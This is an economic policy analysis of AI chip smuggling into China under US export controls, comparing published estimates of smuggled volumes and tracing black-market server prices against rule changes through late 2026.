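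Enforcement also differs, because China's customs service was protecting its own government's revenue, whereas the United States has to enforce chip controls largely in other countries. An importer who evades a tariff often brings in goods that would have arrived anyway, but a smuggled B300 gives China computing capacity that the ban would otherwise have kept out.

Bans on farm products are a closer comparison in this respect. Ferrier (2008), in *Illicit Agricultural Trade*, modelled how a sudden import ban pushes prices apart in two regions and gives smugglers a reason to trade between them. *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, a study of Costa Rica's ban on Mexican avocados, estimated that smugglers brought in 4,668 to 10,232 tonnes a year, up to four times what Costa Rican growers produced. They did so even though buyers could legally get local avocados. These figures are a poor guide to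 how many chips are smuggled, though, since anyone can buy avocados in bulk without the seller asking what they are for.

### How domestic chips and remote access compete with smugglers

If a Chinese chip offers better value than the best permitted import, it lowers the maximum price a buyer would pay for a smuggled chip. At the prices Epoch AI assumed, a buyer who can get Huawei's Ascend 950DT would pay up to about 3.4 times the list price for a smuggled B300 to train models, compared with 5.16 times if the H20 were the only alternative. For work limited by memory, the same buyer would pay little more than the list price.

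Those figures assume that Huawei's chips perform as well as their specifications suggest. If the 950DT fell short by about a quarter, as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the ceiling for training would rise to about 4.5 times the list price. Limited production also matters, because a Huawei chip that takes a year to arrive does little to reduce what a buyer would pay for a smuggled one now.

Remote access is a closer substitute for a smuggled chip, because the customer can rent the same B300 in a data centre abroad. Grunewald and Aird say a company might still prefer to own its chips, because a provider can cut off access overnight and adds its own profit to the price.

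Suppose that renting a B300 over its working life costs 1.1 times its list price, after subtracting the cost of the power and staff that the provider supplies. Suppose also that the buyer would pay another 10 per cent of list to control its own chips. The buyer would then pay a smuggler up to 1.2 times list. If smugglers need 1.25 times list to break even, the buyer rents.

The November 2026 limits on remote access change this calculation for large customers. A company that needs more B300s than the limit allows can no longer rent them all from one data centre. It would then pay up to 2.57 to 3.2 times list price for a smuggled B300 if it can get H200s instead, and up to about 3.4 times if it has to use 950DTs. A smuggler who breaks even at 1.25 times list can now sell to such a company at a profit. Smaller customers can still rent within the limit, so their incentive to buy smuggled chips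 should change less.

The rule could lower or raise smugglers' costs. Data centres that lose Chinese customers may sell their spare chips, which would give smugglers another source near China. But if fewer data centres abroad serve Chinese companies, a front company that claims to run one may find it harder to buy thousands of chips without attracting attention.

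## How many chips have been smuggled

Smugglers do not report their shipments, and the price of smuggled chips is a poor guide to how many are sold, so analysts extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

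The study counts chips where they leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and again where dealers sell them inside China (resale). A smuggled chip should normally pass both points, so the two counts should roughly agree. Even a company that smuggles chips for its own use tends to buy them through a shell company, and Epoch AI treats the transfer from the shell company to its owner as the resale.

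### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI built a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 from court cases and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two allegations account for almost 90 per cent of that computing capacity. One concerns servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted, and the other concerns about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

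Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the Supermicro servers did, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also assumed that reports are about 80 per cent accurate. It then divided the resulting total by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, which had a median of 25 per cent.

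A simplified version, using the middle of each range, runs as follows in H100-equivalents:

1. Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000.
2. Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 56,000.
3. All other cases: about 30,000, which brings the sum to 192,000.
4. After the allowance for inaccurate reports: 192,000 × 0.8 = about 154,000.
5. After the allowance for undetected smuggling: 154,000 ÷ 0.25 = about 616,000.

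Epoch AI's own median for this route is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It differs from the simplified result because Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total.

### How the detection rate drives the total

The last step affects the estimate most. With the same 154,000 H100-equivalents of known smuggling, the estimated total varies eightfold across the detection rates that Epoch AI considers plausible.

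| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,540,000 |
| 25% | 616,000 |
| 60% | 257,000 |
| 80% | 193,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total.

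New information about a single case can also change the total a lot. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and then said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing Megaspeed from the calculation above would cut the total from about 616,000 chips to about 435,000.

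However, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* later alleged that one network arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* puts the number of restricted chips the network helped move into China at 240,000, more than all the chips in Epoch AI's database. If none of those chips are in the database, the two totals together equal 85 per cent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. That would mean either that investigators have already found most of the smuggled chips or that the estimate is too low.

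That inference depends on an uncertain figure. Grunewald notes that some of the 240,000 chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power. It also says that the broadcast it summarises did not establish how much hardware physically reached China.

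The assumed detection rate of 25 per cent should rise as investigators find more smuggled chips. Adding a newly discovered case of 240,000 chips to the database and dividing by 25 per cent again would raise the estimate by 960,000, even though those 240,000 chips may already be part of the estimated total.

### Counting what dealers sell

The resale count avoids the detection rate but needs other guesses:

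chips smuggled per year = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through dealers

To estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 dealers and spoken to 25 of them, while *The New York Times* had found nearly 100 shops and spoken to 11. Epoch AI assumed that each dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through dealers. The geometric mean of the first range is about 75 dealers, which is roughly twice the low figure and half the high one, and the geometric mean of the second is about 1,565 chips per dealer. Multiplying these two figures, then dividing by 0.82 to include chips that did not pass through dealers, gives about 143,000 smuggled chips.

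Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate than the number of dealers. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, but the largest smugglers may not advertise.

The simulation also requires an assumption about how closely dealers' sales rise and fall together. Treating each dealer's sales as independent makes the total look more certain than it is, because high and low figures cancel out. If all dealers instead share one average, a single extreme value is multiplied across the whole market. Epoch AI compromised by letting sales differ between dealers while applying a shared shock to the whole market.

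It widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers for 2025, when fewer reports counted them, and allowed for larger operations during the H20 restriction. The resale count for both years has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation because indictments state specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than the simple average of 530,000 and 700,000, which is 615,000, because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals and averaging spreads their effect over more of the results.

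Averaging also narrows the interval, because an extreme draw in one simulation is usually averaged with an ordinary draw in the other. That is justified only if the errors in the two counts are independent. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The combined interval is therefore probably too narrow.

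### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In October 2023, the same researchers had given only even odds that the number would exceed 12,500, but they raised their estimate because of press reports. Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that by mid-2024 journalists had found eight networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth over $100 million. At about $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order, those deals alone would total at least 16,000 chips.

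CNAS modelled dealers in much the same way as Epoch AI later did. It also modelled cloud companies set up as fronts, assuming one to ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of those chips to China. CNAS gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using both dealers and cloud companies on a large scale in 2024. Later allegations against cloud companies suggest that they had become a more important route by 2025.

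ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combines the CNAS median for 2024 with its own simulation for 2025. News of the Supermicro case raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the two-year total to 452,000.

The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The medians for the separate years do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined.

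| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
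| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI counts more smuggled chips in each year than the other estimates do, and assumes that they were more powerful. For 2024, it assumes that about 83 per cent were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS model. Most of the remaining chips in the CNAS model are A100s, which each have about a third of the computing power of an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI's average smuggled chip has the computing power of 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk, because Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips such as the B200.

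ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100-equivalent. With the CNAS mix, those chips come to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The three estimates fall within each other's intervals, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and sales volumes for 2024 largely from CNAS. All three rely on the same few press investigations. If those journalists misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

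### Evidence that does not depend on known cases

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade, a method Fisman and Wei used to study tax evasion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because smugglers have to hide the destination from the exporting country, but Chinese law gives them little reason to hide the goods on arrival.

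At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the alleged Supermicro scheme, the missing $3.2 billion would be around 100,000 chips. That would be over a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years, all moving through one country. The two sets of records can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example if Malaysia lists a server as an export to Singapore and China later records it as coming from Malaysia.

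Searches for individual shipments have found far fewer smuggled chips than the estimates. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents, so it would miss servers that smugglers labeled as tea or toys.

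ChinaTalk added up every source of chips and estimated China's total computing capacity at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague independently estimated it from the computing that Chinese models need for training and use, and got nearly the same number. The second estimate is a check on the total but not on smuggling, because both figures are too rough to rule out a much larger or smaller contribution from smugglers.

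### The share of China's computing

Epoch AI's median is roughly a third of the computing capacity inside China at the end of 2025. At the top of its interval, smuggled chips would be the majority. ChinaTalk reaches a smaller share, partly because it includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
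| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% |

Excluding remote access, smuggled chips make up 25 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6 per cent of the inference capacity. China also obtained about a million H20s that year, and CNAS assumed that TSMC had made enough dies for Huawei to build at least 750,000 Ascend 910Cs.

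Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's capacity to run models than of its capacity to train them, because legally imported H20s, with their fast memory, add far more to inference than to training. Smuggled chips add about equally to both, since a B200 has a little over twice the H100's computing speed and memory bandwidth.

### Are the quantities too small to matter?

Smuggled chips seem to make up a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, about 3 per cent by Epoch AI's median estimate. Dealers often sell them in batches of a few hundred, which may end up scattered among many buyers. ChinaTalk doubts how much of the smuggled hardware companies can use in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service it. A developer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips gains little from small, unsupported installations spread across the country.

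China's supply from other sources is a better comparison than the world total for judging what the controls achieve. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production had given China roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents increases that by more than half and raises China's share of the world total from 5–6 per cent to 8–9 per cent. The smuggled chips alone provide computing capacity comparable to that of xAI, a leading American AI developer.

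Some single orders have also been large enough to train an advanced AI model. One reported deal involved 2,400 H100s, more than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Military research may need fewer chips, and C4ADS found that most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips in its study had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

### From A100s to Blackwells

CNAS cites reports from 2023 of smugglers selling A100s in batches of tens, though it notes that some of these chips may have come from legal stockpiles. In 2024, H100s were the most common smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing capacity tripled.

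This could be because the fixed costs of smuggling make the most powerful chips the best value, or because smugglers took whatever Nvidia was making. Blackwells went on sale in December 2024, and Supermicro employees allegedly began diverting them the following April. The *Financial Times* called the B200 both the "most sought-after" chip and the most "widely available", which fits either explanation.

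Separating the two would require comparing the smuggled chips with what legal buyers abroad bought at the same time. If Blackwells made up more than half of Nvidia's sales abroad in 2025, older chips were a larger share of smuggled chips than of legal purchases. ChinaTalk's estimate can't help, because it is based on the assumption that smugglers prefer the best chips. Epoch AI's mix for 2025 depends heavily on the two largest allegations, for which it assumed that 50 and 80 per cent of the chips were B200s.

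Some evidence suggests that smugglers do not strongly prefer the newest chips. A100s still made up between a sixth and a third of the smuggled chips in the 2024 estimates, more than a year after the H100 went on sale. Tom's Hardware also reports that the network accused of moving 240,000 chips dealt mostly in H100s and H200s, although some of those shipments may predate Blackwell. Smugglers therefore seem to have moved from one generation to the next more because of what Nvidia was producing than because they preferred newer chips.

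### Smuggling in 2026

Most of the evidence for 2026 consists of new allegations. In November, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips combined probably made up almost half of China's computing capacity, close to the 52 per cent in ChinaTalk's figures. Grunewald also estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States began to allow their sale. Nvidia later reported licensed sales that would come to about 80,000, but some of those chips may not have crossed the border.

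If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace, they would bring in another 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be at least six times the capacity of the licensed H200s and more than half of Huawei's expected output for the year. Epoch AI is unsure whether smuggling will continue at that pace, because authorities have recently disrupted several large operations.

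## Whether smuggling and prices followed the rule changes

If the performance gap drives smuggling, smuggling should grow when a rule change widens the gap and shrink when one narrows it. The price premium should move less, because competition keeps prices near the smugglers' costs unless supply runs short. Changes since 2022 in what China could legally buy give five tests of this, all rough because demand and enforcement changed at the same time as the rules.

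| Period | Performance gap | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 3.2, then 1.0 once the H800 arrived | Little smuggling |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | 6.7, rising to 15.2 | More smuggling |
| April to July 2025 | More than 15.2, and no legal chip with fast memory | More again, including from companies that mainly run models |
| July to December 2025 | 15.2, rising to 23.6, with the H20 allowed again | Less than during the ban, if H20s arrive |
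| 2026 | 3.5 on paper | Less, if H200s arrive |

### October 2022 to October 2023: a small gap

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, and plausibly the low thousands. Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion of American AI chips that fell below the threshold. Even 3,000 smuggled H100s at $35,000 each would have been worth about 2 per cent of those orders.

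This fits the model, but CNAS had little evidence. It cited reports from Shenzhen of dealers selling small quantities, and a video of someone who seemed to have four H100s. Journalists had not yet looked hard for larger networks. Shortages explain the trade in A100s better than the performance gap between banned and legal chips does, because the legal A800 computed as fast as the A100.

CNAS predicted that smuggling would grow a week after BIS announced the stricter 2023 rule. It expected Chinese demand for advanced chips to rise, the gap to widen as foreign chips improved while the threshold stayed fixed, and the number of controlled chips in the world to increase, giving smugglers more to divert. Smuggling did grow, but so did all three of these factors, so the correct prediction doesn't show how much the gap contributed.

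### October 2023 to April 2025: a larger gap and a larger trade

The October 2023 rule ended sales of the modified A100 and H100 chips, which Fortune (2023) called a "clever tweak." By the summer of 2024, journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers, and CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year. The low end of its range, 17,000, is still several times its guess for 2023, so it is fairly certain that smuggling grew, although the amount is uncertain.

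The cause is less certain because legal sales also boomed. In August 2022, Nvidia expected the first controls to put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. Analysts estimated that it shipped $12 billion of H20s there in 2024, an average of $3 billion a quarter, according to Fortune (2025). When Chinese companies want that many more chips, some extra smuggling is likely whatever the threshold.

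Prices from 2024 are scarce. Epoch AI lists one deal for about 2,000 chips at $103 million, roughly twice its estimate of the manufacturer's price, and another for 4,800 chips at $230 million, 28 per cent above its estimate. The two premiums differ partly because Epoch AI assumes a manufacturer's price of $25,000 a chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second. At $37,500 a chip, the premium in the first deal would be about 37 per cent.

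A company training models could have justified paying a much larger premium than that. Matching one H100's computing speed with H20s cost about $82,000, while one smuggler's order that year priced H100s at about $50,000 each.

### April to July 2025: the H20 ban

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the government restricted the H20. *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (Singh, 2025) says the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in three Chinese provinces were selling B200s, H100s and H200s.

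The newspaper's report shows that a large trade existed during the ban, but not that the ban enlarged it, because nobody made a similar count for the three months before. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in sales into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its own estimate for 2024 averages about 42,000 chips a quarter. The newspaper counted only sales it could document, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the $1 billion does not by itself show that smuggling increased.

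Two other features of the report weaken it as a test. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the sales, so the total depends heavily on a single firm. Several distributors began selling B200s only in May, when Nvidia's new generation was becoming widely available, so smugglers might have brought in B200s that spring even if the H20 had stayed legal.

Epoch AI's estimate can't show whether smuggling rose during the H20 ban, because Epoch AI assumed that dealers could be much larger in those months. For most of 2024 and 2025, it treated 12,000 chips a year as a high figure for one dealer. For the months of the ban, it included an extreme value of 40,000 a year to account for operations like Gate of the Era. The model would therefore tend to show more smuggling during the ban even if the number of dealers had not changed. The quarterly figures for 2024 can't show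 whether smuggling followed the rule changes either, because Epoch AI divided the annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia was making.

It is more useful to compare the smuggled chips with the H20s that China lost. Epoch AI says China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Spread over roughly 14 months, that is about 47,000 H100-equivalents every three months. The bandwidth figures below use Epoch AI's assumption that 55 per cent of the smuggled chips were B200s, and assume that the rest averaged 4,000 GB/s.

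| | H20s, typical three months before the ban | Smuggled chips, three months of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 billion | $1 billion |
| Chips | about 310,000 | about 24,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 47,000 | about 44,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (million GB/s) | about 1,260 | about 150 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $82,000 | about $23,000 |

Documented smuggled chips alone nearly matched the lost H20s in computing speed, but they replaced only about an eighth of the lost memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Some of these chips would have been smuggled even without the ban, so not all of them replaced H20s. The ban therefore probably reduced China's capacity to run models, even though smuggling continued on a large scale.

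These costs are also why restricting the H20 could create new customers for smugglers. Companies that needed computing speed could already get it from smugglers for less than a third of what it cost in H20s. But companies that mainly ran models had a good reason to buy legally until April 2025, because memory bandwidth cost about twice as much on the black market as it did in H20s.

### July to December 2025: the H20 returns on paper

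Demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken when the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. The model predicts this response from companies that wanted memory bandwidth. But the trade publication DigiTimes reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong. Both accounts could be right if the companies that lost interest had been buying smuggled chips as a substitute for the H20.

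China restricted imports of the H20 almost as soon as export rules permitted its sale. Few buyers had time to receive the chip, let alone change their plans, so the episode is weak evidence about the threshold's effect on smuggling. Epoch AI does not know whether black-market sales recovered after China's restrictions.

### 2026: few H200s reach the mainland

BIS narrowed the gap to 3.5 in January 2026, but Chinese companies could not benefit for months. Chinese customs officers had instructions to block the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. As of May, the United States had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none.

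H200 deliveries had started by mid-July, but Kessler reported only a few chips to Congress, and that count included those sent to Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing later loosened its block enough for ByteDance and Tencent to receive some chips. But most licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* from Tom's Hardware.

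Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Four such companies would account for the 40,000 that Grunewald estimated had entered the mainland. The figure of 600,000 held back in Hong Kong is less certain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes it to two people familiar with the matter.

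The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia had shipped very few before July, so either the estimate is too high or Nvidia recorded most of the sales differently. Nvidia's halt in November stopped new supply from the American side as well.

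In 2026, the United States permits the sale to China of a chip within a factor of 3.5 of the best, but China keeps most of these chips out. The model predicts that this does little to reduce the incentive to smuggle, because buyers compare a smuggled chip with what they can actually get. Evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't show what would happen if Chinese companies could buy such a chip freely.

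### Black-market prices from 2025 to late 2026

The best price series is for servers with eight B300s. In a report carried by The Standard, Reuters found that one cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million in April 2026. The American price rose from about $500,000 to $550,000 over the same period. By mid-2026, the *Financial Times* had found Chinese prices above 8 million yuan.

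Prices then rose much faster. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times those in the United States. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites a $3 million figure from the *South China Morning Post*.

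The premiums below use Reuters' American prices for the B300. From mid-2026 they assume that the American price stayed at $550,000.

| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Eight B200s | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | about $280,000–330,000 | about 50% |
| Late 2025 | Eight B300s | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | about 14% |
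| April 2026 | Eight B300s | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | $550,000 | about 80% |
| Mid-2026 | Eight B300s | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1–1.2 million) | $550,000 | 100–115% |
| Early November 2026 | Eight B300s | $2.8 million | $550,000 | about 410% |
| Late November 2026 | Eight B300s | Up to $3.4 million | $550,000 | up to about 520% |
| Early December 2026 | Eight B300s | $3 million | $550,000 | about 445% |

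These calculations depend on an uncertain American price. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 server sells for nearly $400,000 in the United States. At that price, the premium would have been about 43 per cent in late 2025 and 150 per cent in April 2026. The apparent drop from 50 to 14 per cent during 2025 may therefore reflect different American prices rather than cheaper smuggling. The rise during 2026 is too large to be explained by differences in the American price.

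Tax could also have used up most of the late-2025 premium. DigiTimes reports that Chinese regulations let importers bring in such chips if they clear customs and pay tax. China's value-added tax is 13 per cent, so sellers who paid it would have had almost nothing left from a 14 per cent premium on a $500,000 server to cover freight, false paperwork and risk. They probably bought the servers for less than $500,000 or avoided the tax.

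Older and weaker hardware became more expensive too. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, although the chip was more than five years old. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro workstation card rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* says the card's 96 gigabytes of memory made it especially attractive to AI start-ups.

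H200 prices also stayed high after the chip became eligible for a licence. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's October purchase of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each. That is 70 per cent more than a $30,000 chip with the 25 per cent import charge added. Licensing imports doesn't bring the price down to the official level if few chips arrive.

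### Comparing the prices with the ceiling

The table applies the earlier ceilings (the most a buyer would pay given the best alternative) to a $550,000 B300 server. It assumes that server prices for the alternative chips are roughly proportional to chip prices, and that the buyer needs total processing performance (TPP).

| Best alternative the buyer can get | Ceiling as a multiple of US price | Ceiling for a B300 server |
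|---|---|---|
| H200 at list price | 2.57 | $1.4 million |
| H200 plus 25% | 3.2 | $1.8 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 3.4 | $1.9 million |
| H20 at list price | 5.16 | $2.8 million |

Until mid-2026, the black-market price was below all of these ceilings. In late 2025, the H20 was the best chip the United States permitted, so a buyer training models could have justified paying smugglers more than five times the American price. Smugglers were charging about 1.14 times the American price, evidently because competition had pushed the price down towards their costs.

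A modest narrowing of the gap would not have ended the trade under those conditions. The United States would have had to permit a chip with almost the same TPP per dollar to make a smuggled B300 a bad purchase at 1.14 times the American price. The H200, with a ceiling of 2.57, fell far short of that. Even if China had let in as many H200s as buyers wanted, they could have reduced the number of customers for smuggled chips but not ended the trade.

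By November 2026, asking prices had reached or passed all four ceilings. A B300 server at $3 million was expensive even for the Chinese market, where everything was scarce. Matching the TPP of its eight B300s takes about 28 H200s, which would have cost about $1.8 million at the university's price, before adding servers and networking.

Higher smuggling costs can explain the increase up to mid-2026 much more easily than the jump in November. The earlier example of a smuggler assumed $3,000 of handling costs per chip and a punishment worth $60,000. With those figures, and setting the price equal to the smuggler's expected cost, each multiple of the list price implies a certain chance of capture:

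- At 1.14 times list, about 2.5 per cent.
- At 1.8 times, about 22 per cent.
- At 5 to 6 times, 60 to 66 per cent.

A rise from 2.5 to 22 per cent is conceivable after a major crackdown, particularly if handling also became more expensive. But smugglers are unlikely to have kept working if they expected to lose nearly two-thirds of their shipments. More likely, very few servers were getting through, and sellers with stock could charge as much as the keenest buyer would pay.

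Asking prices also overstate what buyers pay when there is little to buy. According to 方, a reseller in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had been out of stock for some time and that customers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. But *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes B300 servers still on offer in China in late November, so some sales at these prices are plausible.

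Some buyers could perhaps justify these prices by renting the servers out. A company that bought a server for $3 million and rented it out around the clock for four years would need to charge about $10.70 an hour for each chip to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity and staff. The American rate in late November was $7.19. Chinese rates would have to be about 50% higher than that, which is possible in a market that has run out of B300s, but the purchase would lose money if supply recovered within a year or two.

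### Demand, customs and sanctions as rival explanations

Several things besides smuggling enforcement could have raised the premium in 2026. Reuters' sources also pointed to strong demand for computing in China. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team reported that use of their models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and the following February and March.

Worldwide demand explains little of the increase. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by $50,000 in the United States and by about $430,000 in China. Chinese demand could explain more, but only if smugglers could not bring in more servers at the old cost. They seem to have done so in 2025, when the estimated capacity they smuggled tripled and the premium was still low at the end of the year. The *Financial Times* found that smuggled chips had once been plentiful enough to make renting a chip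 cheaper in China than in the United States, and that this discount had disappeared by mid-2026.

The timing also suggests that supply tightened. Prices were already climbing early in the year, but Reuters' sources said they rose sharply after the United States prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which closed routes that traders had used. Rising demand probably explains some of the early increase, and it made prices rise more when supply later fell.

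The effects of China's customs freeze are harder to separate from those of the crackdown, since both kept chips out. China had no legal supply of H200s in 2025, so the freeze could not have reduced supply below that year's level. It mainly kept out the legal H200s that buyers expected, and Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over the H200 had pushed up the price of the B300. The freeze may also have hurt smugglers directly if they had been declaring servers openly to Chinese customs, because officers with orders to stop H200s could stop smuggled ones too.

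Fear of American sanctions probably pushed prices down. It led many Chinese technology companies to avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly, which should reduce what they would pay for a smuggled server. They could still rent from smaller firms that took the risk, so the fear may have shifted purchases to other buyers without removing the demand. The formal threat of sanctions had not increased either. AsiaOne reported that Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest pause in more than a decade.

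A worldwide shortage also raised memory costs in 2026, and one trader told the *Financial Times* that this made it harder to move away from Nvidia hardware. But the shortage can't explain why prices rose so much faster in China than in America, because higher memory costs would make new servers more expensive everywhere. It also can't explain much of the tripling in A100 server prices, because those servers were mostly old stock. Buyers who couldn't get newer chips were bidding for hardware already in China.

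### The limits on remote access

The November 2026 rule on remote access is another test, but only a few weeks of evidence are available. Under the model, large Chinese customers who lose rented capacity abroad will turn to smuggled chips. Prices were higher after the rule, at $3 million to $3.4 million, but they had already reached $2.8 million a week before BIS announced it. Most of the autumn's increase must therefore have other causes, unless buyers expected the rule.

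Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals by then. Downing reports that it required its cloud partners to meet a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the hardware Chinese companies could legally buy was also running short. Some customers may therefore have started looking for smuggled servers before the government acted.

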